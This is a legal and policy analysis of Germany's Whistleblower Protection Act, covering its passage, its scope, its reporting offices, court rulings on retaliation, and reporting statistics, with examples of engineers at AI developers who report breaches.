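Germany should have implemented the Directive by 17 December 2021, but the HinSchG did not enter into force until 2 July 2023. Hardly anyone in the Bundestag, the German parliament, opposed protecting whistleblowers, but the parties disagreed about how far the protection should reach. The Directive required Germany to cover certain fields of EU law. Germany could also choose to cover breaches of German law and serious wrongdoing that breaks no law. It added many breaches of German law but left out lawful wrongdoing. The HinSchG protects people only if the breaches they report are on the closed list in § 2, or if they reasonably believe they are.

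### The draft of 2021 and the bill of 2022

The Greens introduced a whistleblower bill in 2018, while in opposition, but it never became law. In early 2021 the federal justice ministry had a new draft. It covered reports of any crime, any offence punishable by an administrative fine, and breaches of a list of further laws. The ministry wanted this broad scope to avoid contradictions and make the law easier to use. A law limited to the Directive's fields would, for instance, protect an accountant who reports a breach of EU procurement rules but not one who reports that a manager is embezzling money.

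The draft never reached the Bundestag. The social democrats (SPD), who ran the justice ministry, governed with the conservative CDU/CSU. In the press release *Blockade der Union endlich gelöst* (2023), the SPD's parliamentary group (SPD-Fraktion) later blamed years of blocking by the CDU/CSU, but this is one side's account of the dispute. Time was also short, because legislative work stopped in June 2021 ahead of that year's election.

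The SPD, the Greens and the liberal FDP formed the next government. In their coalition agreement they promised to protect reports about serious misconduct, even if the misconduct is legal, when the public has a particular interest in learning of it. The bill the government sent to the Bundestag on 19 September 2022 did not include this protection. It was also narrower than the 2021 draft. It still covered all crimes, but it covered fineable offences only if the rule that was broken protects life, health or the rights of employees.

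The government expected the law to cost businesses 200.9 million euros a year plus a one-time 190 million, mainly for internal reporting offices. Because the Directive requires these offices, the government did not regard their cost as a German addition to EU requirements. It estimated the cost to public administration at 219.2 million euros a year. The federal government's new external office was to have 29.5 posts and cost about four million euros a year once it was running.

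### The hearing of October 2022

On 19 October 2022 the Bundestag's legal affairs committee heard ten experts, whose statements are recorded in the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 27. Sitzung* (2022). The business representatives said that companies want to learn of wrongdoing, but they wanted reports to reach the company first. Kristina Harrer-Kouliev of the employers' confederation BDA asked the committee to keep the order of the older case law, in which employees went to the employer, then to an authority and only then to the public. She argued that a company knows best how to end a problem in its own operations, whereas an authority has no insight into the company and has to start with lengthy investigations. Hildegard Reppelmund of the chambers of industry and commerce added that an external report in itself damages a company's reputation.

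The committee could not require people to report internally first, because the Directive forbids it. It could only encourage internal reporting, and both women thought the bill did too little to encourage it.

They also feared abuse. An employee who expects redundancies could file a report to benefit from the reversed burden of proof if dismissed. Reppelmund said that reports abroad had risen before redundancies, but gave no figures. Gregor Thüsing, a law professor in Bonn, described an informer who ignores a well-run internal office and writes to the authority every week. With due care, he could have found out that some of his allegations are false. The overloaded authority misses its deadline, the man goes to a tabloid, and a board member loses his job for no good reason. According to Thüsing, the company could neither discipline the informer nor claim damages. His point about damages is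 fair, since the bill made whistleblowers liable only for intent and gross negligence, as does the final Act. His point about discipline is weaker, because someone who could easily have discovered that his claim was false may not have had reasonable grounds to believe it, and without them he has no protection against dismissal.

Verena Westphal of the industry federation BDI wanted the German law to have the same scope as the Directive. She objected in particular to protecting reports about conduct that obeys a rule but defeats its purpose. She said that whether conduct defeats a rule's purpose is a value judgement that neither employees nor companies can make with any certainty. Reppelmund asked what was supposed to happen after such a report, since the company may lawfully carry on as before.

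These cases mattered most to the other side. David Werdermann of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil rights organisation, reminded the committee of Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who revealed in 2021 that the company, now called Meta, had ignored warnings about harm to teenagers' health. Werdermann considered this scandalous but not illegal, so the bill would not have protected someone who made a similar disclosure in Germany. Annegret Falter of the Whistleblower-Netzwerk, an association that supports whistleblowers, argued that lay people often cannot tell whether misconduct is illegal. She said the courts had needed twelve years to settle whether the deals in the Cum-Ex affair were illegal, in which investors had the state refund taxes that nobody had paid.

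A small dispute at the hearing supports Falter. Louisa Schloussen of Transparency International's German branch described an employee of a clothing company who learns that children in Somalia will sew its products. Schloussen assumed that Somali law allowed this to some extent and that the bill therefore did not cover it. Thüsing replied that Somalia had signed an international convention against child labour in 2014, so the practice was probably illegal. If two experts disagree about an example that one of them prepared, an employee can hardly be expected to judge better what is legal. The rule on reasonable belief helps her when the law is unclear, but not when she knows that the conduct is legal and still considers it dangerous.

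### Gerdemann's proposal for lawful wrongs

The most detailed proposal came from Simon Gerdemann, who leads a research project on whistleblowing law at the University of Göttingen. He fully welcomed the inclusion of German law but wanted another clause to cover serious wrongs (*erhebliche Missstände*). He repeated the idea in *Stellungnahme* (Gerdemann, 2023), written for a second hearing in March 2023. Under his proposal, people could report such wrongs through the normal channels, but could go straight to the public only if the matter was of fundamental importance to the democratic community.

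He mainly argued that many of the best-known whistleblowers had exposed weaknesses in the law rather than breaches of it. He counted Heinisch among them, because her nursing home had too few staff for its patients but, in his account, still met the minimum staffing rules of the time. Authorities have no power to stop such lawful conduct, and only the public can debate whether the law should change. Gerdemann also preferred the word "wrong" to the coalition's "misconduct", because sometimes nobody in particular is at fault. He gave the example of algorithms that endanger fundamental rights.

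Critics of such clauses feared that people would use them as a political weapon. Gerdemann answered that this had not happened in any country, and that the words "serious" and "fundamental importance" would keep the clause narrow. He warned that without the clause, courts might conclude from the closed list that people who report anything else deserve less protection than before, although their freedom of expression still protects them.

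His clause would have protected someone like Haugen. But it would also have restored some of the uncertainty that the statute was meant to remove, since an employee cannot know in advance what a court will consider serious or fundamental. The Strasbourg judges can use such terms because they weigh each case afterwards. Vague terms are harder to accept for an employer who faces fines and a reversed burden of proof. The Bundestag never adopted the clause.

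### The Bundesrat refuses

The Bundestag did strengthen the bill in other respects. On 16 December 2022, it passed an amended text on the recommendation of its legal affairs committee (*Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Rechtsausschusses*, 2022). The amended text required reporting offices to process anonymous reports and offer a channel for them. Schloussen had told the committee that about half of all reports in German companies arrive anonymously. The text also allowed whistleblowers to claim money for non-material harm, such as the distress caused by bullying at work.

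Because the law also regulated the states' civil servants, it needed the consent of the Bundesrat, where the governments of the 16 federal states vote. In February 2023 the Bundesrat refused in a one-sentence decision without reasons. According to Gerdemann, the majority mainly argued that the law would impose disproportionate costs on businesses, especially because it covered breaches of German law as well as EU law.

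Gerdemann thought that limiting the law to breaches of EU law would raise companies' costs rather than reduce them. An internal office would have to sort every report by its legal origin, which would require staff and risk liability for mistakes. This is plausible, since companies had to run the offices in any case. But a wider scope can also bring more reports, and Germany had no experience with such a law to show which effect was larger.

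The coalition first tried to avoid needing the Bundesrat's consent by splitting the law into two bills on 14 March 2023. It left the civil servants and judges of the states and municipalities out of the main bill, so that this bill no longer required consent, and put them into the second. In a motion of 28 March, the CDU/CSU called the split arbitrary and constitutionally doubtful and warned that most public bodies would be left without any rules (Bundestag, 2023). The legal publisher Haufe reports that the coalition gave up the plan because it could not rule out another refusal. On 5 April the government called in the Mediation Committee, in which members of both chambers negotiate when they disagree (Bundestag, *Anrufung des Vermittlungsausschusses*, 2023).

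### What the compromise changed

The mediators reached an agreement on 9 May 2023. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung des Vermittlungsausschusses* (2023) lists their changes, most of which favoured employers.

| Point in dispute | Government bill, September 2022 | Bundestag's text, December 2022 | Final Act, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous reports | Offices should process them | Offices must process them and offer a channel for them | Offices should process them but need not offer a channel |
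| Internal or external report | Free choice | Free choice | Free choice, with a stated preference for internal reports |
| Conduct that defeats the purpose of a covered rule | A breach if abusive | A breach | Can be a breach if abusive |
| Where the breach takes place | No limit | No limit | At the reporter's employer or another organisation she knows through work |
| Compensation for non-material harm | No | Yes | No |
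| Highest regular fine | 100,000 euros | 100,000 euros | 50,000 euros |

The mediators undid the Bundestag's December additions on anonymous reports and non-material harm, returning more or less to the government's bill. On the other points, they made the law weaker than that bill. The limit on where the breach takes place comes from the Directive. Under it, an engineer can report her own company or a supplier she works with, but not a competitor she has only read about.

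The mediators also dealt with some smaller complaints. Reppelmund had objected that companies would have to delete their records of a report after two years and might then lack evidence in court. The Act sets three years and allows longer storage where it is necessary and proportionate. She had also asked for a grace period before companies without an internal office could be fined, and the mediators postponed these fines to 1 December 2023. The presumption of retaliation now applies only if the whistleblower claims to have suffered a disadvantage because of the report.

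People who obstruct reports or retaliate can be fined up to 50,000 euros. The general law on administrative offences can raise this maximum tenfold for companies. Werdermann had asked for fines based on annual turnover because he doubted that fixed sums would deter a company like Meta, but no version of the law included turnover-based fines.

Employers did not get everything they wanted, because the Act still covers all crimes, lets people go straight to an authority, and punishes companies that set up no internal office. The Bundestag accepted the compromise on 11 May, according to the Bundesrat's *Beschluss des Deutschen Bundestages* (2023), and the Bundesrat consented a day later. The Act appeared in the Federal Law Gazette on 2 June and took effect a month later.

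### The penalty for the delay

After opening its proceedings against Germany, the European Commission sent a second warning in July 2022. The government obtained an extension until 15 December 2022 and then announced that the law would be final on 10 February 2023, but the Bundesrat refused to approve it that day. The Commission sued Germany on 14 March 2023, the same day the coalition introduced its split bills.

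The Court of Justice's *Commission v Germany* (2025) records that Germany admitted the delay but gave three reasons for it. Germany had wanted a coherent system that went beyond the Directive, it had needed time to consider the burden on businesses, and the election and the Bundesrat had held up the process. The Court rejected all three reasons because a member state cannot excuse a missed deadline with its domestic circumstances, and because the EU legislators had considered two years sufficient.

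The Commission demanded 61,600 euros a day, which it calculated by multiplying a basic amount of 1,000 euros by 10 for the seriousness of the infringement and by 6.16 for Germany's ability to pay. For the 561 days until the HinSchG took effect, this came to 34,557,600 euros. The Commission demanded another 2,353,120 euros for the following year, at a tenth of the daily rate, because twelve federal states still had no rules on internal offices in their municipalities. The last of these rules arrived in July 2024. Germany had argued that municipal employees could use the external offices in the meantime, but the court held that these did not replace the internal ones.

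On 6 March 2025 the court ordered Germany to pay a lump sum of 34 million euros, as eucrim's *ECJ Ordered Several Member States to Financial Penalties* reports. The Commission had asked for a little more.

### § 2: which breaches people can report

The *Gesetz für einen besseren Schutz hinweisgebender Personen* (2023), published in the Federal Law Gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt), begins its list of reportable breaches with crimes. It covers every crime, however minor and whether or not it involves EU law. This is the law's largest step beyond the Directive. If a manager at an AI developer shows customers invented safety figures to win a contract, this may be fraud, and an engineer who learns of it can report it without searching the Directive's annex for a suitable EU law. The German law would also cover Heinisch's allegation of fraudulent billing.

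The Act also covers offences punishable by an administrative fine, but only if the violated rule protects life, health or the rights of employees or their representatives, such as works councils. Gerdemann illustrated the difficulty of applying this condition with an employee who reports a colleague for parking illegally outside the company. The Act presumably does not cover this, but if the colleague parked in a fire lane, the rule he violated does protect life. The lawmakers left it unclear whether such a general purpose is enough or whether someone must be in more concrete danger. The same question arises with technical rules. If a company can be fined for an incomplete safety document, an employee who wants to report it has to work out whether the duty to write the document protects people's health or only keeps the files in order.

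The Act then lists other fields in which any breach counts, even if it carries no penalty. Number 3 of § 2(1) alone has twenty entries. The entries most relevant to software companies are product safety and conformity, consumer protection, personal data, privacy in electronic communications and the IT security of digital services. Others include railway safety and tobacco. Further numbers cover public procurement, financial supervision, company taxes, competition and the EU's Digital Markets Act. The last number, which has no counterpart in the Directive, covers statements by civil servants that violate their duty of loyalty to the constitution.

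Most entries describe a field rather than a particular statute, and they include German federal and state law as well as EU regulations. New environmental rules are therefore covered from the day they take effect, and the German list stays up to date more easily than the Directive's annex. A law that fits none of the fields still needs its own entry. The Digital Markets Act was not in the government's bill of September 2022, and the Bundestag later added it under a separate number. The Bundestag did the same for the AI Act in 2026.

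The list also produces odd results. Jana Wömpner of the trade union confederation DGB gave the committee the example of an employee who reports that his company rejected an applicant because of her ethnic origin. He is not covered, because this violates the German equal treatment act but is neither a crime nor a fineable offence, and equal treatment is not one of the listed fields. If he reports that the company failed to warn investors of falling profits, he is covered, because the list includes the rights of shareholders. Wömpner wanted the Act to include all rules that protect employees, but the lawmakers did not follow her. In 2023, an engineer who found that a recruitment program rejected applicants of a certain origin therefore had to look for another covered breach, for example of data protection law, to be protected when reporting it.

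Under § 3(2), abusive conduct that complies with the wording of a covered rule but defeats its purpose "can" count as a breach. Reppelmund and Westphal had wanted to limit this category, and the cautious wording partly accommodates them. The category is also of little use to someone like Haugen, because it applies only where a covered rule already exists and the company has undermined its purpose.

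### §§ 5 and 6: state secrets and trade secrets

The Act treats state secrets and company secrets very differently. Under § 5(1), it does not apply to reports that contain information about national security or essential security interests of the state, such as military matters and critical infrastructure, or information from the intelligence services. The German regulation on critical infrastructure also covers large data centres, so if an AI developer's employee reports a security flaw in one, the company could argue that the Act does not apply. The company would have to show that essential interests of the state are at stake and not just its own.

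The Act also excludes classified documents under § 5(2), with one narrow exception. An employee may use a document with the lowest classification level to report a crime, but only to an internal office that the employer runs itself. Gerdemann objected that the formal stamp seems to suffice, whether or not the content deserves secrecy. At the October hearing, he told the committee about a member of parliament who had asked how often the restaurant cars of Deutsche Bahn, the state-owned railway, were out of service. The member got no answer because the information was classified at the second level, which the Act's exception would not cover.

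Werdermann raised the case of Edward Snowden, who in 2013 revealed mass surveillance by the American intelligence agency NSA. The Act would not protect a German Snowden, because it excludes both the intelligence services and most of the documents he would need. Neither objection changed the final text. The Act also excludes information that lawyers, patent attorneys, notaries, doctors and their assistants must keep confidential.

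§ 6 adopts the Directive's rule that people may reveal trade secrets, or information covered by a confidentiality clause, if they reasonably believe this is necessary to expose a breach. By contrast, the Act usually does not protect an official who reveals a classified document. Gerdemann and Nico Herold, a lawyer who also spoke at the hearing, both criticised this imbalance.

### § 7 and §§ 12 to 18: the internal office

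People can choose between internal and external reporting under § 7. The mediators added a sentence saying that people "should" prefer the internal office where it can act effectively against the breach and they do not fear retaliation. Employers had wanted a fixed order, but this is only a recommendation, and ignoring it has no consequences for the employee. Employers should create incentives to report internally first, but they may not make external reports harder, and § 7(2) forbids anyone to obstruct a report.

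§ 12 adopts the Directive's threshold of 50 employees for internal offices, and it gave companies with up to 249 employees all the extra time the Directive allows. A company can have an employee, a department or an outsider such as a law firm run the office (§ 14), and another company in the same corporate group may also do so. Westphal had called this last option very important in practice.

The people who run the office must be independent in this work and have the necessary expertise (§ 15). They may have other duties if these do not cause a conflict of interest. A data protection officer might qualify, but the head of the team that builds a model should not examine reports about that model.

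The channel has to be open to the company's own employees and to temporary agency workers (§ 16). People can report orally or in writing, and they can ask for a personal meeting. The office should look into anonymous reports, but the company does not have to buy a system for asking the sender questions. Herold had told the committee that, according to research, people mainly stay silent because they fear the consequences or do not believe that anything will happen. An anonymous channel with a way to reply would help with both, but the mediators left it optional, which saved costs.

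The procedure in § 17 keeps the Directive's deadlines for confirming receipt of a report and giving feedback. The office must also check whether the report falls under § 2 and is sound, and ask the reporter for more information if necessary. Under § 18, it can then investigate, refer the reporter to another body, pass the case to an authority or close it for lack of evidence.

### §§ 19 to 24: three external offices

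The Federal reporting office at the Federal Office of Justice is the general external channel (§ 19) and receives all reports for which no other external office is responsible. The financial supervisor BaFin receives reports about banks, insurers and securities trading (§ 21), and the Bundeskartellamt, the federal cartel office, receives reports about competition law and the Digital Markets Act (§ 22). The federal states may set up offices for their own administrations and municipalities (§ 20). In 2023 an engineer at an AI developer who wanted to report a breach of product safety or data protection law externally therefore had to turn to the Federal reporting office.

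The offices must also advise people who are still considering a report and tell them that they can report internally (§ 24). Reppelmund thought this information came too late, since anyone who asks an authority for advice has already gone outside the company. But that person has not yet reported anything and can still report internally.

Schloussen pointed out that most people who believe they have discovered a crime would go to the police or the public prosecutor, but under § 3(4) a "report" is only a message to one of the reporting offices, and prosecutors are not among them. Transparency wanted to add prosecutors, but the lawmakers did not. If Heinisch filed the same criminal complaint today, she could not base her protection on the ordinary reporting channels of the HinSchG and would have to rely on older case law, which in principle protects people who go to a prosecutor in good faith.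 To be protected under the Act, she would have to report the fraud to the Federal reporting office, which could then pass the case on.

### §§ 32 and 33: going public and the conditions of protection

The conditions for public disclosure in § 32 are the same as the Directive's. People normally have to report to an external office first, and may go public at once only in exceptional cases, such as an immediate danger to the public interest.

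Falter complained that this allows disclosure only once a crisis is under way. She had in mind the 2022 scandal over salaries, bonuses and weak controls at rbb, the public broadcaster in Berlin and Brandenburg. In her view, the public clearly should have known about it, but it involved hardly any breaches of law, and the whistleblower had not followed the prescribed order of reporting. Stephan Thomae, a member of parliament for the FDP, by contrast, doubted that an employee could judge whether the conditions were met, and feared that a mistaken disclosure might ruin both the company and the employee. Werdermann and Gerdemann both proposed a right to go straight to the press in matters of great public importance, but the final text does not include one. This is a second reason the law would not protect Haugen, who gave her documents to the *Wall Street Journal*.

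§ 33 also follows the Directive in protecting whistleblowers against retaliation if they use a permitted channel and have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and falls within the Act. People who report to the responsible EU bodies are protected under the same conditions. As under the Directive, the whistleblower's motive does not matter. Herold defended this at the hearing by comparing whistleblowers to messengers, whose reasons for delivering a message do not affect its value.

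§ 32(2) is hard to reconcile with these conditions because it forbids people to make incorrect information about breaches public, with no exception for honest mistakes. Only those who do so knowingly risk a fine, but an employee who reads this provision before calling a journalist may conclude that she must be certain of every detail, although § 33 requires only reasonable grounds. In September 2023, two months after the Act took effect, the Whistleblower-Netzwerk complained to the European Commission that the Act violated the Directive on twelve points, according to heise online's *Late whistleblower protection*.

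## Since 2023: the German law in offices and courts

If an employer retaliates against a whistleblower who meets the conditions of § 33, §§ 35 to 37 HinSchG set out what she can claim. The presumption in § 36 that a disadvantage after a report is retaliation was meant to be her main advantage in court. In the few rulings described below, no employee has yet won because of it, mainly because employers can rebut it by showing they decided to act before the report.

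### Remedies, liability and fines

§ 36 prohibits retaliation, and under § 134 of the Civil Code a dismissal that violates a statutory prohibition is void. This matters most during the first six months of a job and in businesses with up to ten employees, where German employers normally need no particular reason to dismiss someone. The law firm Loschelder points out in *Hinweisgeberschutz in der Probezeit* (2026) that whistleblowers have special protection even in these cases.

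Under § 37, whoever retaliates must compensate the whistleblower for the resulting damage, such as lost wages, but she cannot demand a new employment contract or a promotion. If an AI developer passes over a researcher for promotion because of her report, a court can award her money but cannot order the company to promote her.

§ 35 adopts the Directive's immunity for obtaining and passing on information, with the same limits. Franzen (in Giesen and colleagues) concludes that an employer can therefore no longer dismiss a whistleblower merely for opening files in breach of contract.

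A whistleblower who reports false information deliberately or through gross negligence must pay for the resulting damage (§ 38), and the reporting office no longer has to keep her identity secret (§ 9). An engineer who makes a false report because she misread a test log through ordinary carelessness owes her employer nothing under § 38. She may still lose her protection against dismissal if the log gave her no reasonable grounds to believe her report was true.

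The authorities can also impose fines under § 40. The text in the Bundesgesetzblatt sets these maximum amounts:

| Conduct | Highest fine |
|---|---|
| Retaliating or obstructing a report | 50,000 euros, for companies 500,000 |
| Breaching confidentiality deliberately or recklessly | 50,000 euros, for companies 500,000 |
| Breaching confidentiality through ordinary negligence | 10,000 euros, for companies 100,000 |
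| Failing to set up an internal office | 20,000 euros |
| Knowingly making false information public | 20,000 euros |

The tenfold maximum for companies does not apply to a missing internal office, so even a very large company can be fined at most 20,000 euros for not having one. Fines go to the state, not to the whistleblower.

### A dismissal claim, step by step

A dismissed employee has three weeks to sue in the labour court after receiving the written notice, even if she relies on the HinSchG.

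The Federal Labour Court explained the burden of proof in *Urteil vom 4. Dezember 2025* (Bundesarbeitsgericht, 2025). The employee must show that she made a report or a permitted public disclosure, that she met the other conditions of protection, and that she suffered a disadvantage at work. If the employer disputes any of this, she has to prove it. But she only has to assert the link between the report and the disadvantage, without giving details, and the court must then presume that it exists.

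The Koblenz labour court was stricter in a case about a dismissal during the probationary period. According to Loschelder, it held that merely alleging retaliation does not reverse the burden of proof. This is hard to reconcile with the Federal Labour Court's ruling and with § 36(2), which only requires the employee to claim that the disadvantage resulted from her report. The European Commission has criticised several member states for requiring signs of retaliation before the burden shifts. An employee who loses on this point in a lower court therefore has a good argument on appeal.

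Once the presumption applies, the employer can rebut it by proving either that it did not know of the report or that it acted for other reasons, for example because it had already decided on the dismissal. The Federal Labour Court, relying on the Directive's preamble, held that such reasons count only if they have nothing to do with the report. It rejected a reading, suggested by the wording of the Act, that good reasons might be enough even if the report also played a part. The court did not settle what happens when an employer had several motives, because the case did not raise that question.

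The first way of rebutting the presumption is a problem for anonymous whistleblowers. An engineer who reports anonymously is harder to retaliate against, but if her manager guesses who she is and dismisses her, the company may try to prove that nobody knew she had made the report. She would then need evidence that someone did.

If the employee wins, her employment continues and the employer generally owes her the wages for the time in between. Until then she may have no salary. The Directive allows member states to provide financial support during the case, but the HinSchG provides none. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employee can demand to keep working until the case ends if the works council, the elected staff representation, objects to an ordinary dismissal on certain grounds. The Federal Labour Court has now ruled that this right does not exist in the first six months of employment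 or in very small businesses. The HinSchG is often the only protection against dismissal for employees in either situation.

The Act also grants no compensation for non-material harm, because the mediators removed that provision in 2023. German civil law generally awards money for such harm only where a statute provides for it. An employee who keeps her salary while colleagues shun her for a year after a report may therefore have no financial loss that § 37 covers.

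### The sales representative and the pharmacist's signature

The case the Federal Labour Court decided in December 2025 involved a sales representative who had joined a medicines distributor in the Hamburg area in May 2023. On 5 September his superior accompanied him on his visits. A pharmacist was supposed to sign on the representative's tablet to let the company contact him for advertising. The tablet did not work until the two men had left the pharmacy, and the superior then signed in the pharmacist's place.

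That evening the superior asked the human resources department to prepare the employee's dismissal. A more senior manager with the power to dismiss the employee agreed. On 7 and 8 September the employee told the works council about the signature, and on 8 September he reported it by email to a person the council had named. The company dismissed him on 27 September with effect from the end of October.

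The employee argued that his superior knew he would report the signature and wanted to act before he did. The company replied that it had been unhappy with his work since June, and that he was trying to use whistleblower protection as a refuge.

The regional labour court in Hamburg accepted that the Act covered his report, because he could at least assume that the false signature was a crime. It still rejected his claim. According to *Kündigung und Flucht ins Whistleblowing* (Arbeit und Arbeitsrecht, 2025), it held that a dismissal is not retaliation merely because it follows soon after a report.

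The Federal Labour Court confirmed the result. The employee had asserted that the dismissal was linked to the report, so the presumption applied, but the email of 5 September showed that the company had firmly decided on it at least three days before the report. The Act and the Directive protect people against the consequences of a report or disclosure, so knowing about a breach or privately intending to report it is not enough. The court added that a dismissal could not have stopped the employee from reporting.

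This last argument is only partly convincing, since dismissal can make an employee's later allegations look like revenge and cuts off access to further evidence. But the employee in this case had never claimed to have told his superior that he planned to report him, so there was little to suggest that the superior was reacting to such a plan.

The court left open whether the HinSchG protects someone who announces a report and loses her job before she can make it. If an engineer tells her manager on Monday that she will write to the authorities and he dismisses her on Tuesday, she cannot be sure of protection. She avoids this problem if she reports first and tells him afterwards. The ruling thus gives employees a reason to use an official channel before raising a concern informally with the manager responsible, although many companies would prefer them to speak to the manager first.

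### Other rulings, and none known about an AI developer

Loschelder's *Newsletter Arbeitsrecht* (2025) describes another employee who lost his job during his probationary period in September 2023. His employer told the works council that his concepts and recommendations were deficient and that he worked slowly and without structure. He argued that the dismissal was retaliation, but his appeal failed.

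On 29 May 2026 the regional labour court of Lower Saxony rejected two managers' claims for damages and compensation for pain and suffering against a large car manufacturer, reportedly Volkswagen. It allowed an appeal to the Federal Labour Court, as the law firm Heuking reports in *LAG Lower Saxony Dismisses Damages Claims of Two Whistleblowers* (2026). An appeal could let the federal judges clarify what whistleblowers can claim beyond keeping their jobs.

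Employees whose disputes arose before the new rules had even less chance of using the presumption. In *Keine Anwendung der Vermutungsregel des Art. 21 Abs. 5 der Whistleblower-RL* (LArbG Nürnberg, 2021), the regional labour court in Nuremberg refused to reverse the burden of proof because Germany's deadline for implementing the Directive had not yet passed.

It is unknown how often the burden of proof has decided a case. The reporting offices must publish figures on reports and their outcomes, but not on retaliation claims. In the Hamburg case the presumption applied but the employer rebutted it, and the Koblenz court did not apply it. These rulings are too few to support an estimate of employees' chances. Many German dismissal disputes end in a settlement, and an employer that expects to lose because of the presumption has a reason to settle. The presumption may therefore help employees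 in cases that never reach a judgment.

None of these rulings is known to involve an AI developer. The German list has covered breaches of the AI Act only since July 2026, so a dispute over such a report has not had time to pass through the appeal courts. An engineer can rely on the general rules about the burden of proof, but she cannot yet look up how a court decides whether she had reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act, or which technical documents she needed to hand over.

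EU law may settle some of these questions. The Hamburg report concerned a suspected crime under German law, which Germany had voluntarily added to the Directive's scope. The Federal Labour Court was therefore free to decide without asking the Court of Justice of the European Union, and it also considered the answer obvious. Reports about the AI Act fall under the Directive itself. If the Directive's meaning is in doubt, the Federal Labour Court would normally have to refer the question to the Court of Justice. The resulting ruling would apply across the EU, but the referral would prolong the case. Even without a referral, the Hamburg employee waited more than two years after his dismissal for the final ruling on it.

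### Reports to the Federal reporting office

The Federal reporting office received 410 reports in the second half of 2023 and 1,802 in 2024. In the first half of 2025 it received more than 1,400, according to *Jahresbericht 2024* (Externe Meldestelle des Bundes, 2025). It also received 814 requests for advice in 2024 and more than 1,000 in the following six months.

The office attributes the growth to rising trust and awareness. In July 2024 it also introduced an online channel that lets it ask anonymous whistleblowers questions, and more than 90 percent of reports now arrive through that channel.

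The annual report does not state how many reports fell within the office's remit. *Die Institutionalisierung externen Whistleblowings in Deutschland durch die externe Meldestelle des Bundes*, by the Munich criminologist Kölbel (2025), gives more detail. He analysed the office's records on all 2,212 reports up to the end of 2024 and a sample of 272, made up of every seventh report up to mid-November. He also interviewed seven members of staff. Because the reports are confidential, the office's staff had to fill in his questionnaires on the sample, so his figures partly reflect their judgement of their own work.

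In 448 cases, about a fifth of the total, the reporter had no work-related connection to the matter. Some reported things they had seen online or in their neighbourhood. The HinSchG does not cover such reports. Since October 2024 the office has counted the obvious cases as requests for advice, which lowers their share in the later figures. 21 percent of all reports fell outside the HinSchG or were too unclear to assign to a field of law. For another 14 percent, the office had not yet recorded a field.

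The largest group, with 786 reports, was a mixed category of mainly suspected crimes, such as tax offences and unpaid social security contributions. Occupational safety and working conditions followed with 418 reports, and data protection with 92. Product safety was not among the fields with at least ten reports. The staff said they had not yet received reports of serious crime, and they rated only 13 matters in the sample as highly important beyond the person reporting them. The office therefore had little experience with reports about dangerous technical products when breaches of the AI Act became reportable.

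### What happened to the reports

In 2024 the Externe Meldestelle des Bundes passed 71 cases to public prosecutors and 143 to other authorities, such as those for labour protection, data protection, tax and the environment. That is roughly one referral for every eight reports, though the office sometimes refers a single report to several authorities. Companies or public bodies opened internal investigations in 23 cases. Prosecutors told the office that they had opened investigations in 33 cases, and it heard of no court proceedings. Some of the other authorities inspected workplaces and stopped violations, for instance in fire safety and food hygiene.

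Kölbel shows where the cases drop out. At first, staff classified 570 of the 2,212 reports as possible crimes, but by early 2025 they had passed only 108 to prosecutors. In his sample, 76 reports initially looked like crimes:

| What happened to the 76 reports | Number |
|---|---|
| Still open | 20 |
| Passed to prosecutors | 21 |
| Passed to other authorities | 7 |
| Passed to the employer | 2 |
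| Closed because the Act did not apply or the report lacked substance | 16 |
| Closed in another way | 10 |

A low referral rate can have causes other than poor work by the office. Some reports contain too little information to investigate. In others, the whistleblower does not reply to questions, and the office cannot pass the case on because it does not know which details would reveal her identity. This is a particular risk with anonymous reports, which made up 58.5 percent of the total. If an engineer reports anonymously and stops checking the online mailbox, she may miss the office's questions and the case may end.

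The office is also short of staff. The government had planned 29.5 posts, but at the beginning of 2025 the office had eleven. It almost always confirmed receipt on time, but staff often examined a report closely only as the three-month deadline for feedback approached. They handle urgent dangers first, and so far such cases have been rare. If someone reports that an AI developer is about to release a dangerous model, staff may examine the report in time only if the person who first skims it recognises the danger.

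### Reports inside companies

Kölbel reviewed international research, much of it based on experiments and some on data from real organisations. Many people who learn of wrongdoing at work stay silent, mainly because they fear the consequences, and most of those who speak up first turn to someone inside the organisation. Only a single-digit or low double-digit percentage of those who know of wrongdoing report it outside the organisation, for example to an authority, often after an internal report has failed and a conflict with their superiors has escalated.

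His own sample only partly fits this. In 41 cases, the files showed that the person had already told a superior or someone similar, but in only six cases had the person used an internal office of the kind the HinSchG requires. Business representatives had feared in 2022 that people would bypass their employer's office. The figures cannot show how many do, because in two-thirds of cases the office handling the report did not know what the person had tried before.

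Internal reporting offices at smaller companies often receive few or no reports. The business association Pro Honore surveyed about 270 German firms online between November 2024 and May 2025 and also conducted interviews. The newsletter Compliance-Plattform (2025) reported that 52 percent of the firms had a reporting office. About 76 percent of those offices had received no report in the previous year, and another 21 percent had received between one and five.

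The survey is not representative. Around four in ten firms had fewer than 50 employees and were generally not required to have an office, and managing directors filled in 62 percent of the questionnaires. If an office receives no reports, it can mean that nothing is wrong, that employees talk to their superiors instead, or that they are afraid, and a survey of managers cannot show which. Only about 34 firms had received any reports, so the figures on what was reported come from a small sample. More than half of these firms had received reports of misconduct by employees, and 44 percent had received reports of misconduct by managers. In 39 percent of cases, the report led to consequences under employment law.

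Almost half of the respondents thought that a reporting office did little or nothing to improve company culture, while about a fifth thought it helped. Thirty-eight percent complained about bureaucracy, but 43 percent had no problems putting the law into practice.

A larger survey by the software company EQS and the University of Applied Sciences of the Grisons had more favourable results. It covered 2,200 companies in six European countries and the United States. According to Compliance-Plattform, 58 percent of the German companies had an internal office, and they considered 57 percent of the reports and complaints they received relevant and substantial. EQS sells reporting systems and so has an interest in showing that they are useful.

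In the Bundestag, business representatives expressed a fear of abusive reports. The German companies in EQS's survey classified 12 percent of reports and complaints as attempts to discredit the company or a person, and the share was no higher where people could report anonymously. Staff at the Federal reporting office told Kölbel that obviously abusive reports were very rare. Neither the survey nor Kölbel's study shows how many employees file a report to protect themselves against an expected dismissal. The Hamburg ruling makes this tactic less promising, because an employer can still dismiss an employee if it can document that it decided to do so before the report.

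## 2024: what the AI Act makes reportable

An engineer at an AI developer has whistleblower protection only if she reports a breach of a covered law, or reasonably believes that she does, so she needs to know what the law requires of her employer. For AI, most of these duties are in the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 but applies in stages. In July 2026, a few days before the largest group of duties was due to apply, the EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

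### Article 87 and recital 172

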